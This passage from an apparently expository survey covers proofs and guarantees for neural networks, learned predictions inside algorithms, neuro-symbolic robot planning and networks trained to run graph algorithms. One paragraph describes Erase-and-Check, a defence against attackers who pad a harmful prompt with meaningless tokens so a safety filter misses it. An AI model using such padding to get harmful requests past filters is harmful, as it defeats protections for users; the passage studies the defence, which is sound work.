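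Most proofs about image classifiers therefore begin with a picture that a person has already labelled. The precondition covers all pictures that differ from it by at most a small amount in each colour value, and the postcondition is that the label stays the same. If each of a picture's 3,072 colour values can move up or down by one step, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible pictures. No test could cover them all, though a person would see hardly any difference between them. The proof does not apply to a new photograph of the same subject taken a second later, so the evidence for new photographs is still the network's score on test images.

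More natural changes are harder to cover. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a realistic problem for a robot, a camera moving in a room. Its preconditions allow the camera to move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. Of 100 such instances, α,β-CROWN proved 93 and refuted six.

Another approach uses a second network to define the images. In a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the contract requires the estimate to be close to the distance given to the generator. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so the precondition is a range for each of the five inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 instances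 and found counterexamples for 12.

A similar benchmark joins an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Two of the inputs give the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. The proofs apply only to images from the generator, which makes the generator part of the specification and therefore of the trusted base. Someone still has to find out whether a real camera produces similar images.

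The specification problem comes from perception, not from neural networks themselves. When a network estimates where a record lies in a database, the contract can limit the error of the estimate. When a network plans power flows, the contract comes from the laws of electricity, such as the rule that the power entering and leaving a junction must balance. The winner proved all 194 instances in the benchmark that includes database estimates and 62 of the 69 instances about power flows.

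### Finding preconditions automatically

If nobody can write down a useful precondition, a program may be able to find one from data. *DeepSafe* groups labelled examples into clusters that share a label and proposes a region around each cluster in which the network should always give that label. Reluplex then either proves that it does or finds a counterexample. The regions follow the shape of the data instead of having one fixed size around every image. A cluster can still contain points that should have another label, and the proof does not rule this out.

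In 2019 Divya Gopinath and colleagues inferred preconditions from a network's internal behaviour by looking for patterns of active and inactive ReLUs that always led to the same kind of output. In the small network above, the pattern "h1 active, h2 inactive" occurs exactly when x1 > x2, and y is then x1 − x2. So "x1 > x2" is a precondition for that simpler formula, and the weights are enough to find it. In a large network, a complete pattern may cover only a tiny region of the input space, so they looked for short patterns that cover many inputs.

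Shibbir Ahmed and colleagues (2024) adapted Dijkstra's weakest preconditions in a tool called DeepInfer. It starts with a condition on the network's output and works backwards through the layers to infer conditions on the input data. An exact calculation would produce the same explosion of cases, so DeepInfer uses a simplified description of the network. If new data violate the inferred conditions, users can treat the prediction as suspect.

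These methods describe what a network does, which may differ from what it should do. If a network always mistakes cyclists for pedestrians, a program can infer an accurate precondition for that mistake.

Language models can also help write specifications. The safeNLP benchmark covers two classifiers, one that recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and one that recognises medical questions. The designers used simple edits and Vicuna, a language model, to reword sentences without changing their meaning. Another model turned each version into 30 numbers. The smallest box that contains all versions of a sentence became the precondition, and the classifier must classify every point in the box correctly.

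The classifiers had been specially trained on these boxes, yet 662 of the 1,080 contracts (61%) were false. A false contract does not prove that a rewording of the sentence fools the classifier, because the counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The box may also leave out rewordings that Vicuna did not generate, and those it did generate may not preserve the meaning. The proofs cover the small classifier but not the larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

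### Shorter proofs from an understood mechanism

Verifiers normally treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) investigated whether knowing how a network works can shorten a proof about it. They trained small transformers with a single attention layer to output the largest number in a list. There are 16,777,216 possible lists of four numbers when each number has 64 possible values, so a computer can try them all and calculate the exact accuracy. Each number added to the list multiplies the possible lists by 64.

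The transformer solves the task by giving most of its attention to the largest number and then copying that number to the output. A proof can use this mechanism to check many lists at once. For a given largest number, a program calculates the most attention the other numbers could draw away. If the copying step still produces the right answer, the transformer is correct on every list with that largest number.

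The method proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy, for example that it is correct on at least 90% of all lists. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to test an explanation. A verifier program takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. Researchers don't have to trust the explanation, because a poor one leads to a weak bound or a long calculation, not a false guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

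Gross and colleagues also found an obstacle that will probably be worse in larger networks. An explanation accounts for most of what the weights do but leaves small errors with no visible pattern. A worst-case proof has to allow for the possibility that all these errors make the result worse. As the errors add up through the network, the bound can become useless even if they nearly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead, but the result would no longer be the same kind of proof. They also could not shorten the proof much for the copying step. Their transformers lacked two standard components of language models.

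Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to networks with one hidden layer that combine rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements form 14,400 ordered pairs. Their proof ran about three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier studies of the same task gave no useful bound on accuracy, which showed that they were incomplete. The method is still far from working on large networks, since this was only a threefold speedup on a problem that a computer can check exhaustively.

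*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related idea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Researchers often study how a model's attention behaves on one input. The paper proves bounds on the attention for a small region around the input, so a finding does not depend on one exact set of numbers. It covers the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers separately, with five text samples for each. The proofs apply to what happens inside those layers and do not bound what GPT-2 writes.

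### Language models in 2026

A full contract for a language model would have to cover every prompt, for example by guaranteeing that none leads to instructions for making a weapon. There is no formula for "instructions for making a weapon" either, and there are too many prompts to check one by one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and word fragments), so there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model, without examining its weights, may have to try every prompt. A proof has to use the model's structure or restrict the prompts to a set with a simple description.

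Proofs are easier when they cover only the answers to a single prompt. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (2025) uses this to calculate guaranteed limits on how often a model's answers will follow a rule, such as not revealing an email address. The method requires a rule that, once broken, stays broken however the answer continues.

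BEAVER calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that a language model's answer follows a given rule. It extends partial answers one token at a time and adds up their probabilities. Suppose that complete answers that follow the rule have a total probability of 0.55, partial or complete answers that break it have 0.15, and unfinished answers that still follow it have 0.30. Then the probability that the model follows the rule is between 0.55 and 0.85. Extending more of the unfinished answers narrows this range, and the limits are valid whenever the calculation stops. BEAVER's evaluation covered privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language in five models with 4 to 70 billion weights.

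This guarantee about a large language model differs in kind from the one for ACAS Xu. It gives a probability rather than excluding the bad outcome, and it covers one prompt at a time, so even a slightly different prompt needs a new calculation. It also depends on a program that can recognise a violation, which is easy for an email address from a known list but hard for toxic language.

Other guarantees apply to the software around the model. Erase-and-Check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues developed, protects against attackers who add meaningless text to a harmful prompt so that a filter no longer recognises it. The program deletes tokens from the prompt in many ways and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the program tries to remove, one of these versions is the original harmful prompt. The program therefore blocks the attack whenever the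 filter recognises that original prompt.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) surveys the work on large language models and similarly concludes that no existing method proves what the complete transformer will do in the worst case. Existing methods certify wrappers such as Erase-and-Check, give statistical guarantees for a particular distribution of prompts, search for failures, or monitor actions while the system runs.

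## Learned predictions as inputs to an algorithm

The simplest way to combine a learned model with a proved algorithm is to let the model's predictions supply some of the algorithm's input. The value of the proof then depends on how the algorithm uses the predictions. A bad prediction of where a number lies in a sorted list makes the search slower, but a bad prediction of how long a road takes to drive can make the algorithm choose the wrong route, because it has no other information about the road.

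### Searching from a guess

Researchers now call an algorithm learning-augmented if it uses a model's predictions to save time or money but keeps a guarantee in case the predictions are wrong. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) introduces the idea with the example of someone looking for an Agatha Christie novel in a bookshop, who starts near the beginning of the crime shelves, not in the middle.

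Their search starts at the position h that the model predicts. If the item there is smaller than x, the program looks 2, 4, 8 and more places to the right, doubling the distance until it reaches or passes x or runs off the end of the list. It then runs an ordinary binary search on the last stretch. One way to write this part is:

```
i ← h + 1
step ← 2
while h + step ≤ n and t[h + step] < x:
    i ← h + step + 1
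    step ← 2 · step
if h + step ≤ n and t[h + step] = x:
    return h + step
j ← the smaller of h + step and n + 1
run the binary search from i and j
```

If the item at h is larger than x, the program does the same to the left.

These lines make the invariant of binary search true. Every item before i is smaller than x, because the program has compared x with the item at i − 1 and the list is in order. Every item from j onwards is larger than x, unless j is n + 1, when there are no such items. The proof requires only that h be a position in the list, and the program can guarantee that by moving any guess outside the list to the nearest end. The answer is therefore correct for every prediction, even a random one.

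The prediction affects how many items the program examines. The table gives the maximum for a list of a million items, where ordinary binary search examines up to 20.

| Places between guess and target | Items examined, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 900,000 | 39 |

If η is the prediction error, the doubling takes about log₂ η steps. The final search takes about as many, because the range it searches is roughly as long as the error, so the total is about 2 log₂ η. A close guess avoids most of the steps of an ordinary binary search, while the worst guess roughly doubles their number.

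This calculation leaves out the time the model needs to make its guess. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, that most guarantees of this kind omit it. Examining 20 items is so fast that a large neural network would take far more time than it saved. Several learned indexes in the survey instead use straight lines fitted to the data to predict where a record lies in a database.

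Some of these indexes come with a proved limit on the prediction error, so the program only has to search that far on either side of the guess. This is faster, but the answer is correct only if the limit holds. If someone adds records without updating the index, the program might report that a stored record is missing. Zhao and colleagues stress that such a limit applies only to the fitted data, and that a worst-case guarantee needs a fallback that searches a wider range.

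A single predicted position can also be a poor summary of what the model has learned. If a record is equally likely to be near the start or the end of a list, a guess in the middle is far from both. In *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (2024), the model instead supplies a probability for every position. The program alternates between checking the middle item of the remaining range and checking the item that splits the predicted probability in half. Because every other step still halves the range, bad probabilities at most roughly double the number of steps an ordinary binary search would take.

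### What a wrong prediction costs

Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii judge these algorithms by two measures. Both take the quantity an algorithm tries to minimize and compare its value with the lowest value possible for someone who knew the future. Consistency is the ratio between the two values when the predictions are perfect, and robustness is the highest that ratio can get when they are arbitrarily bad. A later article, also called *Algorithms with Predictions*, adds that the algorithm's value should rise gradually with the prediction error and that a model should be able to learn to make the predictions from a reasonable number of examples.

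Binary search does well on both measures because the error cannot exceed the length of the list. Their second example, renting skis, involves a harder choice. Suppose skis cost $1 a day to rent and $100 to buy, and the skier does not know how many days she will ski. If she rents for 100 days and then buys, she never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. If she keeps renting because she relies entirely on a forecast that she will ski for only a few days, and then skis for a thousand, she pays $1,000 instead of $100.

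A compromise is to choose a number λ between 0 and 1. The skier buys on day 100λ if the forecast is for more than 100 days, and on day 100/λ otherwise. With λ = ½, these are days 50 and 200:

- If the forecast correctly predicts a long season, she pays $49 in rent and $100 for the skis, or $149 instead of $100.
- If it wrongly predicts a long season and she stops after day 50, she pays $149 instead of $50.
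- If it wrongly predicts a short season and she skis past day 200, she pays $299 instead of $100.

The skier has to choose λ before she knows how good the forecast is. She then pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest cost if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong. Setting λ to 0.1 gives limits of 1.1 and 11. According to Zhao and colleagues, no rule without randomness can improve on this trade-off when the purchase price is high.

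The skier has skis every day no matter how bad the forecast is, so the prediction affects only what she pays. Similarly, an optimisation program with a "warm start" begins with a predicted solution, such as yesterday's, and repairs it until it reaches the exact answer to today's problem. A poor prediction makes the repair take longer, but the answer is still exact.

Using a prediction sometimes preserves only part of an algorithm's guarantee. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a list of dangerous web addresses. It never misses an address in the set but occasionally flags one outside it. In a learned Bloom filter, a small model recognises most of the set, and an ordinary filter stores the addresses the model misses. Developers can find all the missed addresses in advance because the set is fixed, so the combined filter still never misses an address in the set. But they have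 to estimate the rate of false alarms from test queries, and Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii warn that it may be higher if later queries differ from those.

### Predictions that decide what the problem is

Suppose two routes to a station take 10 and 12 minutes, but a learned model predicts 13 for the first and 12 for the second. Dijkstra's algorithm takes the predicted travel times as given and returns the second route, so the driver loses two minutes. The algorithm has still met its contract, which requires only that the route be the shortest for the travel times supplied.

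A network may also predict a negative length, which would violate the algorithm's precondition. A program can enforce the precondition by clamping the predictions, replacing every negative one with 0. The proof then applies, but a predicted time of 0 for a road is still wrong, and it makes the algorithm more likely to choose that road.

The driver also needs the predicted times to equal the true ones. No program can enforce that without the true times, which would make the prediction unnecessary. Experience may not reveal an error either. The driver takes the second route, arrives after 12 minutes as predicted, and never learns how long the first would have taken. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system's decisions can hide the outcomes needed to judge its predictions. Routing decisions can also change the data on which developers later train the model.

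A weaker guarantee is possible if the errors are limited. Suppose every predicted length is within 10% of the true one:

- The true length of the chosen route is at most its predicted length divided by 0.9.
- Its predicted length is no greater than that of the best route.
- The predicted length of the best route is at most 1.1 times its true length.

If the predictions are within 10% of the true values, the chosen route is at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times as long as the best one. This 10% limit is a new precondition, and for a network that reads raw traffic data, the evidence for it is usually a set of test results.

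The size of the errors is also a poor guide to the quality of the decision. Predictions of 15 and 18 minutes for the two routes are wrong by 5 and 6 minutes but lead to the right choice, while predictions of 11.5 and 11 minutes are wrong by only 1.5 and 1 but lead to the wrong one. Some researchers therefore train the model to reduce the travel time of the chosen route instead of the prediction error. This is difficult because the chosen route stays the same as the predictions change and then suddenly switches, so training requires a smoother substitute for the actual travel time.

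In a longer chain of components, the guarantee for the last component compares its result with the best solution to the problem it received, which may differ from the original problem. Zhao and colleagues show that a guarantee for the whole chain needs a separate limit on how much each stage can distort the problem for the next. They found no such guarantee for routing with predicted traffic in the work they surveyed.

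### The algorithmic bottleneck

Harris and Ross faced this difficulty in their 1955 railway study, before anyone used neural networks for such estimates. They were looking for what is now called a minimum cut, the lowest-capacity set of lines whose closure would separate one part of the network from another. Its total capacity equals the greatest possible flow between the two parts.

For example, suppose two lines run from A to B, with capacities of 30 and 20 trains a day, and one line runs from B to C with a capacity of 45. At most 45 trains a day can get from A to C, and the bottleneck is between B and C. If someone estimates the capacity of the line from B to C at 55, the algorithm places the bottleneck between A and B instead. An engineer who relied on that answer would build new track in the wrong place.

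Harris and Ross knew of no tested formula for a line's capacity, and wrote that even experts relied largely on judgment. A neural network could learn to estimate capacity from raw data, but it would still have to reduce everything it had learned about a line to one number. Veličković and Blundell call this the algorithmic bottleneck, and point out that it harms the results most when there is little data for estimating the number.

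A predicted average can be correct and still leave out information an algorithm needs. Suppose one road takes 10 minutes on four days out of five and 40 minutes on the fifth, while another always takes 17. An algorithm that compares averages will choose the first road, which averages 16 minutes. But a driver who has to catch a train in 20 minutes should take the second. More training data would not change the algorithm's choice, because the predicted average is already correct.

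Which facts are relevant also depends on the task. Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who present the robot planning system *UniPlan*, give the example of fetching an apple. The robot needs to know whether the apple is fresh if it is for eating, and how it looks if it is for decoration. No fixed description of a room can anticipate every need, so UniPlan stores photographs and uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to extract the relevant facts after the instruction arrives.

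A program can sometimes detect that facts are missing. In *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025), robots try out actions such as stacking one object on another. If an action succeeds once and fails once, although the recorded facts predicted success both times, a relevant fact must be missing or a recorded one must be wrong. The system then prompts a model to propose a new fact that distinguishes the two cases.

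Veličković and Blundell prefer to avoid the bottleneck by replacing the algorithm with a neural network. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor* (He, Nerem and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this replacement can make a system less reliable and less interpretable where the stakes are high and users need a certificate that the answer is right.

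### Finding out which part failed

Keeping the algorithm separate from the learned model makes errors easier to find, because people can read the values that pass between them. In the route example, an engineer can compare the predicted times with measured ones and see that one prediction is 13 when it should be 10. If the algorithm has a proof of correctness and its trusted base is sound, the fault must be in the predictions or the problem statement.

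Errors are harder to trace when one model does everything. *VLAN* (2026) tested whether navigation models named the correct type of obstacle and whether their predicted movements succeeded. With Meta's Llama-3.2-11B, the movements succeeded in 24.6% of cases, but in most of these (20.1% of all cases) the model had named the wrong type of obstacle. The stated obstacle was therefore a poor guide to how the model chose its movements. When a model named the right type and still failed, the researchers could not be sure that its choice of movements was at fault, because the model might have misjudged where the obstacle was.

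Faults are easier to tell apart when the planner is separate from the learned model. A symbolic planner receives a list of facts, a goal and a set of actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) combined such a planner with a vision-language model to control a two-armed robot. The combination outperformed a model that planned by itself by an average of 17.5%. The researchers could also sort the failures by cause. In some, the model mistook an apple for a tomato. In others, it described the situation with incomplete or contradictory facts. Sometimes the planner produced a valid plan for the wrong task, such as moving an object to a plate instead of a cutting board.

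### How well perception and planning work together

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs in simulation. In one, a vision-language model chose the actions directly from a picture. In the other, the model answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" and a symbolic planner used the answers. The model also checked the facts before and after each action, and the planner made a new plan if they were not as expected.

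On tasks with coloured blocks, the planner design solved 46% and the model alone 9%. On household tasks, the planner design solved 5% and the model alone 34%. These are averages over several versions of each design and five openly available models. The blocks were easy to see, and the tasks required tracking their positions exactly. In the household scenes, the model made more mistakes about the facts, and these accumulated. If a plan depends on 50 facts and the model has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it gets all 50 right only 36% of the time. Merler and colleagues think the model alone did better on the household tasks partly because it could draw on general knowledge about households.

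*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) found that models identified objects very reliably but had much more trouble identifying the relations between them, such as which object is on top of another. Mistakes about the objects also led to mistakes about the relations.

In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) kept the planner but gave it more information. Their system reads the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" for each fact, and combines them across successive pictures. It then collects the most likely situations until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that works in all of them.

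Suppose the probability is 0.6 that the robot is holding a book and 0.9 that a bowl is in the cabinet. If the facts are independent, the four possible situations have probabilities of 0.54, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.8, the system selects the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.90. The bowl is in the cabinet in both, so the plan can rely on that, but it has to work whether or not the robot is holding the book.

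Azran and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on household tasks from ViPlan. They removed the information about hidden objects that the simulator supplied in the original tests. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Household tasks | Model alone | Planner with one set of facts | Planner with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
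| Hard | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

The differences are large, but the number of trials was probably small, since the percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 15, 14 and 9. On medium and hard tasks, the first plan was valid no more often with probabilities than with one set of facts, so the improvement there must come from later stages, perhaps because the system combines evidence from several pictures and does not change its plan after a single doubtful answer.

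Azran and colleagues also proved that the selected situations include the true one if the errors for all the facts add up to less than the threshold. The error for each fact is the difference between its probability and its true value, which is 1 or 0. In the example, if the robot is not holding the book and the bowl is in the cabinet, the errors are 0.6 and 0.1. They add up to 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8, and the true situation is the second one selected. When the true situation is among those selected, a plan that works in all of them will succeed, provided the actions have the effects the planner expects. But nobody can check whether the errors add up to less than the threshold while the robot is working, because calculating them requires knowing the true facts.

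## Neural networks trained to carry out algorithms

Another way to combine learning with an algorithm is to train a neural network to carry out the algorithm's steps. The network can pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next, so nobody has to reduce everything known about a road to one predicted length. Veličković and Blundell presented this approach in 2021 as neural algorithmic reasoning.

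### Encoder, processor and decoder

These networks usually work on a graph, meaning a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, called edges. A road map is a graph whose nodes are towns. The network has three parts:

- The encoder turns the data about each node and edge, such as the length of a road, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers.
- The processor updates the vectors. At each step, every node receives messages calculated from its neighbours' vectors and combines them with its own. The same processor runs at every step, like the body of a loop.
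- The decoder turns the vectors into an answer, such as the previous town on the shortest route to each town.

To train the network, researchers run the real algorithm on many randomly generated graphs and record its variables after each pass. They call these records hints. In the earlier example of Dijkstra's algorithm on four towns, one hint would be that the recorded distances to B and T are 3 and 7 after the program finishes A. Training adjusts the weights so that the decoded vectors match both the hints at each step and the final answer as closely as possible. A network trained only on final answers can more easily learn a shortcut that works on the training graphs but fails on others.

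The goal of this first stage is for g(P(f(x))) to approximate A(x) on every artificial input x, where A is the algorithm, f the encoder, P the processor and g the decoder.

The second stage adapts the network to raw data. Researchers freeze the processor, meaning they stop changing its weights. They replace the encoder with one that reads, for example, live traffic measurements, and the decoder with one that outputs the fastest route. Then they train only the two new parts on real examples. With the new encoder, a person no longer has to convert the measurements into the algorithm's input.

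Veličković and Blundell's main example is XLVIN, a system that Andreea Deac and colleagues built in 2020. It imitates value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best action in every situation but needs to know what each action leads to. XLVIN learned from less data than more traditional methods. It also compared favourably with ATreeC, a system that applies value iteration directly to predicted numbers and performs worse when there is little data for predicting them.

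### Whether the guarantee survives

The proof of Dijkstra's algorithm does not carry over to a network that imitates it, because the proof assumes exact steps and the network only approximates them. A small error in one distance can change which town comes next. According to one group of researchers, a proof for the network would have to show that a network of the chosen design can carry out the algorithm, that any such network which fits the training data well enough does carry it out, and that training will find such a network.

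In 2024 Artur Back de Luca and Kimon Fountoulakis constructed transformers that simulate graph algorithms, within limits set by numerical precision. But they chose the weights by hand, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova point out in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) that it is unclear whether training can produce networks that work as generally.

Even with a perfect processor, researchers who attach a new encoder cannot check whether its output meets the algorithm's precondition. Dijkstra's algorithm requires that no length be negative, which a program can check. But the frozen processor receives vectors, and nobody has a formula for which vectors represent a permitted map. The new encoder may also produce vectors unlike any that the processor received while learning the algorithm. Veličković and Blundell hope that the method will let algorithms work on inputs well beyond their original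 preconditions, where the algorithms' original guarantees do not apply.

### Almost every node right, every graph wrong

Breadth-first search, one of the simplest graph algorithms, explores a graph in layers, starting with one node, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. For each newly discovered node, the algorithm records a neighbour in the previous layer as its parent, choosing the one with the lowest number if there are several. Following the parents from any node leads back to the start along as few edges as possible.

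Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested networks on this algorithm and five others using SALSA-CLRS, a benchmark that Julian Minder and colleagues published in 2023. The older CLRS benchmark usually tests networks on graphs four times as large as those in training. SALSA-CLRS trains them on random graphs with at most 16 nodes and tests them on graphs with up to 1,600. The table gives the results for breadth-first search with a Pointer Graph Network, a standard design, averaged over five training runs. The last column shows how many graphs the network would get entirely right if errors at different nodes were independent.

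| Nodes in graph | Nodes right | Whole graphs right | Whole graphs right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 85% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% | 53% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.000000003% |

In the last row, a score of 98.5% means that about 24 of the 1,600 nodes in each graph have the wrong parent. The chance that all 1,600 are right is 0.985^1600, or about 3 in 100 billion.

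More whole graphs were right than the calculation predicts, so the errors were not quite independent. The difference is much larger for another task, choosing a set of nodes with no edges between them. On graphs of 1,600 nodes, the same type of network got 98.9% of nodes and 5.2% of whole graphs right, whereas independent errors would leave about 2 graphs in 100 million right. The mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the graphs or some of the five trained networks.

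How much the errors matter depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants a single route with ten edges needs only ten correct parents, and at 98.5% each the chance of that is about 86%. The network was less accurate on other algorithms. On graphs of 1,600 nodes, it got 84.5% of nodes right for shortest paths and 23.1% for depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back. It didn't get every node right on any graph for either algorithm.

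Researchers often report only the share of correct nodes. On the older benchmark's graphs of 64 nodes, a network called G-ForgetNet got 99.14% of nodes right for Dijkstra's algorithm. If errors at different nodes were independent, it would get about 58% of the graphs entirely right.

### A network with a finite number of states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova think that ordinary networks fail on larger graphs because their vectors drift to values that never occurred in training. A correct algorithm can't drift this way, because every step leads to another state it allows. They therefore built a network that must stay within a fixed set of states.

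In Yandex Research's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning*, each node in breadth-first search is either "discovered" or "not discovered", and each edge is either "pointer", meaning that it leads to a parent, or "not a pointer". After every step, the network scores each possible state and keeps only the highest-scoring one. This removes any error in the scores that doesn't change which state scores highest. Mylonas and Spyropoulos use the same idea in their sorting network with named states.

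The second change is to attention, the component that sets how much each neighbour's message counts. Ordinary attention gives every neighbour some weight, usually proportional to e raised to its score. If the right neighbour has a score of 5 and all the others have 0, the right one gets 91% of the weight when there are 16 neighbours, but only 8% when there are 1,600. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova use hard attention, in which each node takes only the message with the highest score, so the number of neighbours does not affect the strength of that message.

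The third change stores numbers such as road lengths in a separate channel from the states. A length can take infinitely many values, so turning it into one of a few states would lose information. The network uses these numbers to break ties between neighbours in equally good states. In breadth-first search, for example, each node's number determines which discovered neighbour becomes the parent.

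Many algorithms also have to calculate new numbers. Here the network only sets switches, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. The new number on an edge is

inc + keep × (old number on the edge) + push × (number at the node)

where the network sets inc, keep and push to 0 or 1. Suppose town A is at distance 1 from the start and the road from A to B has length 2. With inc at 0 and the other two switches at 1, the result is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, the length of the route to B through A. The network doesn't have to learn addition, which is an advantage because earlier research had found that some networks trained to add real numbers never learn to do so exactly.

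The researchers began training with soft choices of state and neighbour, which an optimiser can improve gradually, and sharpened them until they were almost all-or-nothing. They also started each training step from the correct state in the hints instead of the network's own last output. With an ordinary network, this can hide errors that build up in use. A finite-state network that makes the right transition reaches exactly the state in the hint, so no error builds up.

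The trained networks got every node right in every graph on all six tasks, at every size up to 1,600 nodes and in all five training runs. Training for one task took less than an hour on one graphics processor. A single network could also learn all six tasks. Without the finite states, the same design did no better than the ordinary networks.

### Proof by checking every transition

Perfect test scores are still only test scores, but the finite states also make a proof possible. A node's next state depends on its present state and on the one message it receives, and the message depends only on the states of its sender and the edge between them. With so few states, a person can list every combination and run the trained network on each. For the nodes in breadth-first search, the network has to produce these results:

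| State of the node | State of the sender | Next state of the node |
|---|---|---|
| Not discovered | Not discovered | Not discovered |
| Not discovered | Discovered | Discovered |
| Discovered | Not discovered | Discovered |
| Discovered | Discovered | Discovered |

The edges need a similar list, and the attention scores need checking too. A discovered neighbour must always score higher than an undiscovered one, so that a node with any discovered neighbours takes its message from one of them. The separate numbers must only break ties between equally good states.

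If all these checks succeed, the statement "the network's states match the algorithm's states" is an invariant. It is true at the start, when only the starting node is discovered, and every step preserves it. This argument holds for a graph of any size, because each node reads one message however many neighbours it has. The network therefore does what the algorithm does, and the algorithm's proof of correctness applies to the network too.

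General network verifiers face a much larger problem, because they must handle continuous ranges of numbers and cases that multiply with each added unit. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoid this by restricting the network before training. They checked the transitions of their trained networks by hand, so the guarantee depends on their list of cases and the code around the network being correct. Rounding can also affect the arithmetic on lengths. The guarantee covers only one set of weights, so anyone who retrains the network has to repeat the checks.

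In *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning*, Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) trained networks to describe each node using human-chosen concepts, such as "has a visited neighbour", and to calculate the output from those concepts alone. A program could then extract rules from the weights, for instance that breadth-first search should continue while some unvisited node has a visited neighbour. The rules worked on graphs five times as large as those in training. But they describe only the last part of the network, which turns concepts into outputs. An ordinary network still computes whether a node has a visited neighbour, and the rules do not show that it does so correctly.

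### What the finite states cost

The states in the successful experiments came from the hints, so someone had to know the algorithm already, run it on the training graphs and describe its steps in terms of a few states. The researchers also set the network's number of steps to match the real algorithm's run on the same graph. A user who does not want to run the algorithm first would need another stopping rule, such as a safe upper limit on the number of steps.

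Hard attention also limits what the network can calculate in one step. A node in an ordinary network can average the values of all its neighbours at once, while a node that reads a single message needs several steps, so the present design cannot express the steps of some algorithms in the older CLRS benchmark. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova expect additions to the design to help, but they do not claim that training will always produce a correct network.

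The researchers also tried to train the network on breadth-first search without hints, but it never achieved a perfect score. In the best attempts, a network with k node states used a different state for each layer, one for nodes one edge from the start, another for nodes two edges away, and so on. This worked for roughly the first k layers and failed beyond them. Breadth-first search can be done with two node states and two edge states. The researchers note that with so few states, a perfect score on varied test graphs would imply that the network works on graphs of any size, because it has too few states to number the layers by distance.

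The design that allows the proof also makes it harder to use the network for its original purpose, which was to avoid the algorithmic bottleneck of reducing raw data to single numbers. The finite-state network handles a road's length as one number in a separate channel, so an encoder for raw traffic data would still have to predict that number. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova leave real-world data to future work.

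### Language models told to follow an algorithm

A language model needs no special training to attempt an algorithm, since a user can put the pseudocode in the prompt. The best-known test of how well this works used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A short program solves it:

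```
move(n, from, to, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n − 1, from, spare, to)
        move disk n from "from" to "to"
        move(n − 1, spare, to, from)
```

The program makes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, which is 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and each had 25 attempts at every size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero at about eight or nine disks. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. The same happened with a second puzzle, in which two rows of checkers swap places.

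In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. A program running the standard solution would make the same first 1,023 moves in both cases, because the solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for 10.

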